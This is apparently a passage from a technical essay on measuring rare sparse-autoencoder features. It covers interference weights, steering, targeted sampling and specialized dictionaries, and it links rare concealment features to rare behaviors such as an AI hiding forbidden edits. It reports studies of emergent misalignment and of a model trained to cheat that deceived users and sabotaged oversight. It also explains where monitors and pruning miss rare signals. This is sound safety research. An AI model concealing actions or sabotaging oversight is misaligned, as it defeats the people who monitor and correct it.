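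If A is the target, the denominator of TWERA is an average that depends only on A's 20 firings. One more or one fewer token on which both features fire would change the factor from 0.3 to 0.45 or 0.15. If A is the source, the denominator comes from B's 50,000 firings, so the factor is tiny. TWERA therefore ranks a rare feature's effects on common features near the bottom, even though those are the effects a lab would most like to see. A simple alternative is to divide ERA by the source's firing rate, which gives the average contribution per firing of A. Here it is 0.2 times the virtual weight, but this estimate still comes from two tokens.

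Ameisen and colleagues also note that many extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores, which means that the co-occurrence statistics do much more than filter out interference. They add that both scores leave out influence that passes through attention, and that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. Suppose feature A suppresses a feature for telling the user about a problem. The more completely it does so, the less often the two fire together, and the closer both scores get to zero.

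### Interference in models small enough to check

Testing such scores requires knowing which connections are real. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, built small networks that squeeze many features into fewer dimensions, such as 100 into 20. They removed each connection in turn and called it real if the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) then rose by more than a small threshold. In a more realistic version of the network, real connections and interference overlapped in size, so a cutoff on the weight alone could not separate them.

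Olah and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random seeds. In the simplest version, the real connections were clearly positive both times, while the interference varied independently between runs. This comparison is attractive for rare features because it doesn't require features to fire together, but it does require retraining the model as well as the dictionary. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

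*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the idea to a real one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, which expand into 331 million virtual weights. The paper scores each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output distribution would move if one removed the weight:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities $p$. The formula is a second-order approximation to the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The researchers averaged it over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when they remove the weight, so it is positive for weights that improve the model's predictions.

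For some weights, the researchers calculated effectiveness from how the target feature would activate without the source's contribution. This method can also detect inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss, where the source holds the target at zero. The source has to fire, but the two features never have to fire together.

Effectiveness filtered out the most obvious interference. The useless connection from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than that token's most effective connections. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07, which the paper rounds to 0.1. For comparison, the trained model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than a uniform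 guesser's.

Helpfulness is closer to what one wants to know, but estimating it takes far more data because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers used a billion tokens to estimate it for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

### What an average can discard

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over all tokens, so pruning by either one may remove a connection that matters a great deal on one token in 100 million. The paper doesn't examine this case, but its cutoffs allow a rough calculation. Removing 70% of the weights meant dropping those with an effectiveness below $1.3\times10^{-10}$, and removing 85% meant dropping those below $8.0\times10^{-10}$.

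| Change in output when the connection acts | Average if it acts on 1 token in 100 million | After removing 70% | After removing 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | $1\times10^{-8}$ | Kept | Kept |
| 0.05 nats | $5\times10^{-10}$ | Kept | Removed |
| 0.0045 nats | $4.5\times10^{-11}$ | Removed | Removed |

A connection that transforms the output would survive both cuts, which limits the danger, but the last row can matter more than it appears to. Suppose a connection adds 3 to the logit of one token, such as the start of a forbidden command, and so raises the token's probability from about one in 20,000 to one in 1,000. The effectiveness formula for a single token gives $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,a^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability with the connection and $a$ is the connection's contribution to its logit. The result here is about 0.0045 nats, so both cuts would remove the connection even though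 it makes the token about twenty times as likely.

The loss is an even weaker check. A connection that improves the prediction by one nat on one token in 100 million lowers the average loss by $10^{-8}$ nats. Removing a million such connections could in principle raise the loss by only 0.01 nats.

These cutoffs apply to one tiny model, and a larger model would have different ones. The general point is an inference from the formulas, but it applies to any score that multiplies an effect by its frequency. Olah and colleagues raise a related concern. They think alignment research can probably mostly ignore interference, but they write that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". As a safeguard, a lab can also rank connections by their average effect when the source feature fires, though for rare features this ranking would be based on very few observations.

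### Shrinking a noisy effect

Suppose the lab averages feature A's effect within each of its four documents, and these four averages have a mean of 0.30 nats and a standard deviation of 0.20 nats. The standard error of the mean is then $0.20/\sqrt4=0.10$ nats. With so few documents, the standard deviation is also uncertain. A 95% interval that allows for this, using Student's $t$, runs from −0.02 to 0.62 nats, so the lab can't rule out that A has no effect.

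As with firing rates, the lab can combine A's data with what it knows about other features. Suppose the true effects of comparable features follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0=0.02$ and standard deviation $\tau=0.05$. If $n$ independent firings have an observed mean of $\bar y$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the shrunken estimate is

$$\mu_0+w(\bar y-\mu_0),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

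With $n=4$, the weight is $0.0025/(0.0025+0.01)=0.2$, and the estimate is $0.02+0.2\times0.28=0.076$. More firings with the same mean would raise it:

| Independent firings | Weight on the feature's own data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.076 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.30 |

If the lab treats all of A's firings as independent even though they come from four documents, the estimate more than doubles and the interval no longer includes zero (see the row for 20).

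The row for 100 firings should make the lab doubt its prior. An average of 0.30 over 100 firings is more than five standard deviations from what the prior predicts, so feature A probably doesn't belong with the comparison group. A prior with a wider tail works better here. If 1% of features came from a second distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate for 100 firings would be 0.30, with practically no shrinkage. For four firings the estimate would be only 0.085, so the wider prior hardly helps there, as with firing rates.

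### Why the largest effects are overestimates

As with firing rates, shrinkage matters most when the lab found a feature by sorting a list. Suppose it measures 10,000 rare features with four independent firings each, and their true effects follow the normal prior above. The observed effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.10^2}=0.11$, larger than that of the true effects. The largest of 10,000 normal values is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the top feature will show an effect of about 0.45. Its true effect will average only about 0.11, because it ranks first partly due to a large true effect but mostly due to sampling error in its four firings.

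With 100 firings per feature, the largest estimated effect would be about 0.23 and that feature's true effect about 0.20, an overestimate of only about 0.03. This difference in overestimation creates a second problem when a list includes both rare and common features. If the lab adds 10,000 features with 100 firings each and the same distribution of true effects, about 200 of the rare features will show an effect above 0.25, but probably none of the common ones will. Anyone reading the top of that list would wrongly conclude that rare features tend to have larger effects.

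If the prior is right, the shrinkage formula corrects for this by reducing the observed 0.45 to 0.11. A lab that doesn't trust its prior can split the data, as it would for pairs, using two of each feature's four documents to select features and the other two to measure them. Selection doesn't inflate the second measurement, but the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14. It would be better to measure the selected features on new firings.

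### Steering a feature that seldom fires

Steering lets the lab study a feature's effect without waiting for it to fire again. Templeton and colleagues split the model's activations into the part that the dictionary reconstructs and the remaining error. At every token, they set one feature in the reconstruction to a fixed value, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge. The features they steered weren't active in the original text, so the method can also produce data on a feature that fired four times or never.

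But the model may never enter such a state on its own. The researchers typically had to use values outside the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with related ones, and steering changes only one of them. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

The maximum observed activation is an unreliable unit for measuring intervention strength on a rare feature, because it depends on how many times the feature fired. If activations follow an exponential distribution, the maximum of 20 firings is on average 3.6 times the mean, while the maximum of a million firings is 14.4 times the mean. An intervention at "five times the maximum" would therefore be about four times stronger for a feature with a million firings than for one with 20 firings and the same mean. It is safer to set intervention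 strength relative to the feature's mean activation when it fires.

A steering experiment can also confirm less than it seems to. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when they hold attention patterns fixed, steering a source feature is almost guaranteed to change a directly connected target, because the change follows from fixed weights. Only the indirect effects further downstream test whether their account of the model is correct. If a lab steers feature A and a target responds, the lab may only have measured the virtual weight again, including its interference.

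The most serious problem is that a feature's effect can depend on the context. Adding a concealment feature while the model processes a recipe shows the feature's effect on recipes, but the lab wants to know its effect halfway through a coding task, when the model has just made a forbidden edit. Steering on 1,000 random texts would reduce a standard error of 0.10 to about 0.006, but the estimate would be for the wrong situation. The lab should steer on texts that resemble the ones where A fired.

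The lab can also test steering on common features, whose natural effects it can measure by ablation. If steering predicts those effects well, the lab can use the steering result for A as the prior mean in the shrinkage formula, instead of the group average of 0.02. It would still be assuming that the relationship holds for features that almost never fire.

### Predicting side effects before steering

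*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measures how much the effect of steering depends on context, and tests whether a feature's statistics can predict this in advance. For 300 features in each of four models, it adds the feature's direction to the activations on the last token of a passage. The passages include some where the feature fires strongly, some where it fires weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random. The paper measures stability, which is how closely the direction of the logit change on each passage matches that of the average change, and spread, which is the number of later features that change by more than a small amount.

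The stability of the effects varied widely between models. In follow-up tests on new passages, the average cosine similarity was above 0.8 for the groups of features in Pythia-70M but only about 0.2 for those in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same intervention pushed the output in quite different directions on different passages, so the average effect would poorly predict the effect on any one passage.

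The next table uses rank correlations to show how well different statistics predicted the results for features left out of the fitting. The number before the slash is for stability, and the number after it is for spread.

| Statistics used | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.09 / −0.05 | 0.09 / 0.14 |
| Co-occurrence with other features | 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
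| Geometry of the feature's weights | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| Direct effect on the logits | 0.33 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.38 / −0.04 |
| All except activation strength | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.38 |

Co-occurrence statistics predict little by themselves, so it matters less that they are nearly useless for rare features. Feature geometry and the direct effect on the logits were better predictors, and a lab can calculate both from the weights alone, even for a feature that has never fired.

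But the study provides little evidence on whether these predictions work for rare features, because its filter removed them. The features it kept fired on 1% to 2% of passages, or about 20 to 35 times each. On the same passages, Feature A would fire an expected 0.0004 times. The predictions may also be less useful in the large dictionaries where most rare features are found. With a Llama dictionary of 128,000 features instead of about 32,000, side effects were still predictable, but selecting features by the full set of predictors no longer significantly reduced spread.

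## Collecting more firings of a rare feature

Almost every estimate so far has been limited by having only four documents in which feature A fires. A count of $c$ independent documents has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt c$, which is 50% for four. To reduce the error to 10%, the lab needs 100 documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens at A's observed rate. For 1%, it needs 250 billion tokens, and A won't fire on nearly all of them.

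It is much faster to search text where the feature is likely to fire. A lab can search for keywords, retrieve documents that resemble the ones where A fired, keep documents that a small classifier scores highly, or have a language model write suitable text. Any of these might produce hundreds of firings from a few million tokens. But the lab can't use those firings to estimate how often A fires in ordinary text unless it records how it chose the documents.

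### Sampling the flagged and the unflagged text

Stratified sampling divides the text into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by the size of the groups. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all tokens, and the feature fired $c_h$ times in $n_h$ sampled tokens from it, the overall rate is

$$\hat r=\sum_h W_h\,\frac{c_h}{n_h}.$$

Suppose a filter for text about concealment flags 1% of tokens, and the lab samples 10 million tokens from each side of the filter:

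| | Flagged text | Unflagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 1% | 99% |
| Tokens sampled | 10 million | 10 million |
| Firings | 300 | 0 |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 3 in 10 million | 0 |
| Upper limit on the unflagged contribution | – | 3 in 10 million |

The estimate is 3 in 10 million. The flagged part has a standard error of only 6%, but by the rule of three, the unflagged part could add up to another 3 in 10 million. Even collecting a million firings from flagged text would leave the upper limit near 6 in 10 million, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged part.

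The filter gives the lab 50 times as many firings to study, but a plain random sample would have given about the same upper limit on the firing rate. At a rate of 3 in 10 million, 20 million random tokens contain about six firings, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 6 in 10 million.

To lower the limit, the lab has to sample more of the unflagged text. With 2 million flagged tokens and 18 million unflagged ones, it would find about 60 firings, for a standard error of 13%. If the unflagged sample still had no firings, the limit on its contribution would fall to 1.7 in 10 million. Widening the filter helps less, since flagging 10% of the text instead of 1% lowers the unflagged limit by only 9%.

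Bursts raise this limit too. If the feature fires five times in each document where it appears, the unflagged text could contribute 15 in 10 million, five times as much as the flagged text.

### Weighting individual documents

Sometimes each document has its own chance of selection, for instance because a classifier's score determines it. The lab then divides each document's firings $c_i$ by that chance $\pi_i$ and adds up the results:

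$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{c_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole collection. A document with a 1% chance of selection counts for 100 documents. (Applied to a model's outputs, this is importance sampling, which the next section uses.)

The weights remove the bias, but they can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the lab keeps every high-scoring document and one in 1,000 of the rest. It finds five firings in each of 61 documents, 60 high-scoring and one low-scoring. The weighted total is $60\times5+1{,}000\times5=5{,}300$ firings, 94% of which come from the low-scoring document. With $w_i=1/\pi_i$, the effective number of documents is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, or about 1.1 instead of 61. If the lab had missed the low-scoring document, the total would have been 300 and would have looked precise.

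The method also requires that every document that could contain a firing has some chance of being selected. A keyword search never selects documents without the keyword, so the lab has to add a random sample of them. Text that a language model writes to order has an unknown chance of appearing in real traffic, so weighting cannot turn its firings into a rate.

### What unweighted text can still show

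Without weights, firing rates from targeted text apply only to that text, and observed-to-expected ratios can be too high or too low. Suppose two unrelated features each appear in 1% of documents, and the lab keeps only documents that contain at least one of them. Each feature then appears in about half of the remaining documents, so independence would predict both in about 25%, but both appear in only about 0.5%. The ratio is 0.02, so the features seem to occur together far less often than chance predicts, although their true ratio is 1.

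The share of A's firings on which B also fires is safer to estimate. It stays correct if the selection of examples depended only on whether A fired, but selecting them by searching for "hidden shell commands" will inflate it.

Targeted text can also give accurate estimates of effects per firing, provided that the firings the lab found resemble the ones it didn't, but often they won't. Suppose removing A changes the output by 0.5 nats in coding work and 0.1 nats in fiction, and 80% of A's firings in real traffic occur in coding work and the rest in fiction. The average effect is 0.42 nats. If only 10% of the firings found by a keyword search occur in coding work, the lab will measure 0.14 nats. It can correct this by reporting the two effects separately or by applying the same weights as for rates. Targeted text still has an advantage over steering, because the feature fires naturally and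 the lab can use ablation.

### Writing text that makes a feature fire

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate texts that make a chosen feature fire. The researchers look for features that fire in a large reference collection but not in a smaller dataset, and give a language model a description of each one. The model writes a few candidate texts, and the researchers use the SAE to find one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. They put this pair in a second prompt as examples of what to write and what to avoid, and keep only the new texts that activate the feature above a threshold. The target features fired more reliably with this second step than with a description alone.

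They wanted to make better training data, but a lab could also use the procedure to collect more firings of feature A. The procedure requires a description of the feature, which normally comes from text on which the feature has already fired. If the feature has not fired, a lab can instead start from the output tokens that the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output helped find inputs that activate supposedly dead features in Gemma 2 dictionaries.

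This won't work for every silent feature. Some are broken, and a working feature that promotes words about secrecy may fire on text about something else. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gathers evidence about what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both.

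### Deciding where to look next

A lab with several sources of text has to decide how much to take from each. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied this problem for electricity grids. Operators have a short time to find as many as possible of the rare equipment failures that could bring down the system, and there may be over 100,000 candidates to simulate. They can draw candidates from several probability distributions, each based on different engineering assumptions.

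The algorithm, Good-UCB, makes a Good-Turing estimate for each source from its $n_i$ draws, counting as singletons only dangerous items seen once across all sources. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and draws next from the source with the highest total:

$$\frac{\text{singletons from source }i}{n_i}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t)}{n_i}},$$

where $t$ is the total number of draws and $C$ is a constant. The bonus keeps the algorithm from abandoning a source after a few unlucky draws. As a source runs out of new items, its singletons disappear and the algorithm moves on.

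In one simulation, the share of dangerous items ranged from 51.2% in the richest of seven sources to 0.8% in the poorest. By the paper's formulas, the best possible strategy needs about 13 draws per item in a source to reduce the share of undiscovered dangerous items to 1% in every source, while drawing equally from all sources needs about 28. Bubeck and colleagues proved that Good-UCB matches the best strategy as such sources grow.

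For a search among prompts, the sources could be coding transcripts, security forums and fiction, and the items could be the flagged features that have never fired. But the original bonus is far too large for this search. With $C=\tfrac12$, the value in the simulation above, and 21,000 documents in total, a source with 10,000 documents gets a bonus of 168 new features per 10,000 documents. If the best Good-Turing estimate is 6 per 10,000, the bonus is so much larger that the algorithm samples almost equally from all sources. Bubeck and colleagues also found that smaller constants seemed to work better when interesting items were rare.

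A natural replacement, though not one they tested, is the exact Poisson upper limit on the number of singletons:

| Source | Documents read | Singletons | Estimate per 10,000 | Upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding transcripts | 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 13.1 |
| Fiction | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Security forums | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 36.9 |

The lab would read security forums next, because it has read so little of them. If no new features turned up, the limit there would fall below 13.1 after about 2,800 documents in total, and the lab would switch to coding transcripts.

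The theory assumes that no interesting item appears in more than one source, which is clearly false for features. When sources overlap, always choosing the source most likely to give a new item can be worse than planning ahead, even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Good-UCB still beat equal sampling in a simulation with overlapping sources. The guarantee on the number of items found is also too loose to be useful here. With four sources and 40,000 documents, it allows a shortfall of about 30,000 items, but the flagged group has only 200 features.

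### Training a dictionary on chosen text

A lab can also use targeted text to train the dictionary itself. If retrieval raises a concept's frequency in the training text from one in a billion tokens to one in a million, the threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests a dictionary with about a million live features might be enough to include it.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this approach with what they call specialized sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They started with a general SAE with 16,384 features for Google's small model Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to select 13.9 million tokens from a collection of web text, then trained the SAE further on the selected tokens.

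Muhamed and colleagues compared several ways of selecting the text. Dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning, beat BM25, which ranks text by shared words. BM25 did especially badly when they tested the resulting SAE on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the seed itself had the same weakness. Reordering the retrieved text by its estimated influence on the SAE's training brought only a small gain. In the version published in 2025, they put the cost of indexing the collection for retrieval at about $5, compared with about $200 for training a new SAE.

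Even within physics text, ordinary training favors common concepts, because it minimizes the average loss. Tilted risk minimization gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses $L_i$:

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{tL_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero, and it approaches the maximum as $t$ grows. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is 3.7 at $t=1$ and 4.9 at $t=10$. Muhamed and colleagues used $t$ values of 500 and a billion, so their SAEs learned almost entirely from the worst example in each batch. In a test on a tiny model, this reduced the reconstruction error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

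Coverage of rare concepts was estimated from the ten output tokens that each feature promotes most. A token in physics text counted as covered if it appeared on at least one feature's list, and the share covered was computed separately for common and rare tokens. The SAE trained on retrieved text covered a much larger share of rare tokens than one trained further on the whole web collection. Tilting shifted coverage further toward rare tokens. However, the comparison for tilting scales each SAE's total coverage to one, so it doesn't show whether the tilted SAE covered more rare tokens or just fewer common ones. Rare tokens are also only a rough stand-in for rare concepts.

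The best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

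| Dictionary | General | Specialized |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to an eighth of the features | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to an eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialized dictionary improved worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier after removing the features reduced the gain to half a point. The gain remained large only when the general dictionary was too small, a case more relevant to rare concepts. But gender and nursing are common concepts, and the researchers used labeled examples to choose which features to remove. The experiment shows that specialization can fill gaps in a dictionary, but it provides little direct evidence on features that fire once in a million tokens.

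### Later results, and rates that don't carry over

Other researchers have found more specific features by changing the training text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the dictionary with 34 million features had few specific to bioweapons. When the team added synthetic text on the subject to the training mix, the dictionary learned narrower features, including one for modifying pathogens. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on medical text than general dictionaries of the same size, and they had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

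Specialization can damage the rest of the dictionary. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a general SAE further on United Nations debates. The variance it explained rose from 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. They got a better compromise by freezing the old SAE and training a second one, with 1,024 features, on the first one's errors. This raised the variance explained on the debates to 0.77 and left it unchanged on general text. Because the old features don't change, any counts a lab has already collected for them remain valid.

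If the lab retrains the whole dictionary, it must restart its counts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. A specialized dictionary trained from scratch on so little text may therefore contain many features that another run wouldn't reproduce. Starting from a trained dictionary, as Muhamed and colleagues did, probably helps.

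The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues also selected activations for diversity by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, this raised the average size of the activations by 29%, while random selection left it unchanged. Diverse selection usually made features easier to describe but reconstruction worse.

A concealment feature in a specialized dictionary is therefore a new feature, and feature A's 20 firings provide little evidence about its rate. Its rate on the retrieved training text is also unrepresentative, since the lab chose that text to make the concept common. To estimate its rate in ordinary use, the lab has to run the new dictionary on a random or properly weighted sample of ordinary text. If the new feature is narrower than A, it may fire even less often than A in that sample.

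## From a rare feature to the probability of a dangerous behavior

With more firings, the lab can estimate feature A's firing rate more precisely, but it still doesn't know how often the model actually hides an action. Two more numbers link the feature to the behavior. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behavior in which the feature fires. Precision is the share of transcripts with a firing that contain the behavior. If a feature fires in a fraction $r$ of transcripts, with sensitivity $s$ and precision $v$, the behavior occurs in a fraction

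$$b=\frac{r\,v}{s}$$

of transcripts, because $rv$ and $sb$ both equal the share of transcripts that contain a firing and the behavior.

### Sensitivity and precision from a few cases

Suppose feature A fires in 4 of every 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers read 40 transcripts where it fired and find that the model hid something in one of them, a precision of 2.5%. The lab also knows of eight cases of hiding from other sources, and A fired in seven of them, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The estimated rate of the behavior is $0.00004\times0.025/0.875$, or about 1.1 in a million.

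This estimate is very rough. One case in 40 gives a 95% interval of 0.06% to 13% for the precision, so the behavior could be 40 times rarer or five times more common even if the other two numbers were exact. Seven cases out of eight give an interval of about 47% to nearly 100% for the sensitivity, and eight out of eight would raise the lower limit only to 63%. Raising it to 90% would take about 35 cases without a miss. If the behavior occurs in one in a million transcripts, finding 35 cases would take about 35 million transcripts, provided that reviewers recognize every case.

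The intervals also assume that the eight cases are a fair sample. If reviewers found some of them because A fired, or if the lab set A's threshold to fit them, the true sensitivity is probably lower than the estimate. Absorption can also lower sensitivity, when a more specific feature fires in A's place. A lab that searches a dictionary for features that fired in most of the eight cases will find many by chance. A feature that fires at least once in half of all transcripts has a 3.5% chance of firing in at least seven of the eight, and a large dictionary may have thousands of such features.

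Precision depends mostly on how often the feature fires without the behavior. If $f$ is the share of behavior-free transcripts in which it fires, then

$$v=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

If a behavior occurs in one in a million transcripts, a billion transcripts contain 1,000 cases. A feature with 90% sensitivity fires in 900 of them. If it also fires in one in 100,000 of the other transcripts, it adds about 10,000 false alarms, and the precision is $900/10{,}900$, or 8%. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to give the number of behavior-free transcripts the lab would need to test, with no firings in any of them, to show that the false-firing rate is that low.

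| False-firing rate | Precision | Silent transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 47% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million |

Sensitivity matters much less here. In the second row, lowering it from 90% to 47% reduces precision only from 8% to 4.5%. A lab that wants to know how far to trust an alarm should therefore spend most of its effort on ordinary transcripts, which are plentiful. Even 8% precision is useful for review, since reviewers would read about 12 transcripts per real case instead of a million.

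### Features for harmful content

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 1,758 safety-related features in dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find them, the researchers built 10,000 pairs of queries. Each pair contains an original query and a version that a language model rewrote to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. For example, one original reports that a man stabbed two workers at a foot spa, and its rewrite mentions only a physical altercation.

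Weng and colleagues kept a feature if it fired on more than 20% of the originals for some concept and if more than 75% of the queries it fired on were originals. They set the 20% threshold low because a feature usually covers only part of a broad concept.

The 75% precision is for a test in which half of the queries contain the concept. A feature that barely passes fires on 20% of originals and 6.7% of rewrites, so a firing triples the odds that the concept is present. If the feature had the same firing rates for a behavior that occurs once in a million transcripts, its precision would be about three in a million. Ordinary text should cause fewer false firings than rewrites designed to resemble the originals, but a test of this size is too small to measure how many fewer. Even with no firings on 10,000 rewrites, the upper limit on the false-firing rate would be 3 in 10,000.

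In a case study, the researchers asked the model for the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and compared the activations of three features with the share of answers that called the site adult. One feature responded to the meaning of the address and two to patterns in its spelling. On invented addresses that looked pornographic, the first feature was mostly silent, but it fired moderately on some that the model confidently misclassified as real adult sites. This feature therefore seems to track the model's classification of the site. All three features barely fired on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified the site as adult.

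These features respond to harmful subjects, which is different from responding to harmful conduct by the model. Weng and colleagues leave deceptive alignment and self-replication for later work, and they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. The features are also not especially rare. The configuration that produced the most safety features (1,160) has 200 of 20,480 features active per token, so the average feature fires about once in 100 tokens. The researchers had also trained the dictionaries on text about the four subjects.

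### Features that change how a model behaves

Better evidence about behavior comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause using a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o.

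They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving the answers coherent. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

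The rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, even when averaged over a single prompt. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the activation had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

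The perfect separation is partly a result of selection, because Wang and colleagues ranked the features using some of the same misaligned models. The feature also separates whole models, but a lab that monitors transcripts needs to know whether it fires in the particular transcript where something goes wrong.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. From the features whose activation had shifted most, they selected 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Steering with 25 of these produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest one made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also tried features chosen at random from those that had shifted most, and these almost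 never worked. The descriptions therefore helped to find effective features, although four out of five selected features failed. The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect.

A further experiment shows that a feature can become more active without the behavior appearing. For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the feature most, and the feature's average activation rose in 21 cases. But fine-tuning on human-written documents of this kind, tested for three of the features, did not reliably produce coherent misalignment, and many answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same documents produced coherent misalignment in up to 10% of answers. A monitor based only on the feature's activation would have raised false alarms about some of these models.

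### Were the features rare?

The features that mattered in these studies were probably not rare. If a feature's average over one prompt can separate two models, the feature must fire readily in at least one of them. In the dictionaries that Vetter and colleagues used, the average feature fires about once in 1,300 to 5,200 tokens. They found no significant correlation between how often a feature fires and how much misalignment it induces ($r=0.17$), but with 23 features the 95% interval is about −0.26 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation is possible.

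The method was very unlikely to find a rare feature anyway. If the 44 prompts and their answers contain 22,000 tokens, a feature that fires once in a million tokens has a 2% chance of firing in them even once. Vetter and colleagues saw no shift in 73% to 93% of features, most of which presumably never fired on the prompts in either model. The behavior itself was also common, appearing in 17% to 35% of the fine-tuned models' answers.

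The cover-ups in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview are rare. Concealment features were active in them, which is evidence from a few cases about how often the features detect a cover-up (sensitivity), but not about how often a cover-up is present when the features are active (precision). If 1% of ordinary transcripts cross the 99th-percentile cutoff of the monitor in the same card, at most one flagged transcript in 10,000 would contain a behavior that occurs in one in a million transcripts. That precision is acceptable for choosing which transcripts to read, but it means the monitored signals were common.

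When a lab has known cases of the behavior, the baseline is still a plain classifier on raw activations. Dictionary features did not beat it in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. Vetter and colleagues also cite work that found directions for emergent misalignment without a dictionary.

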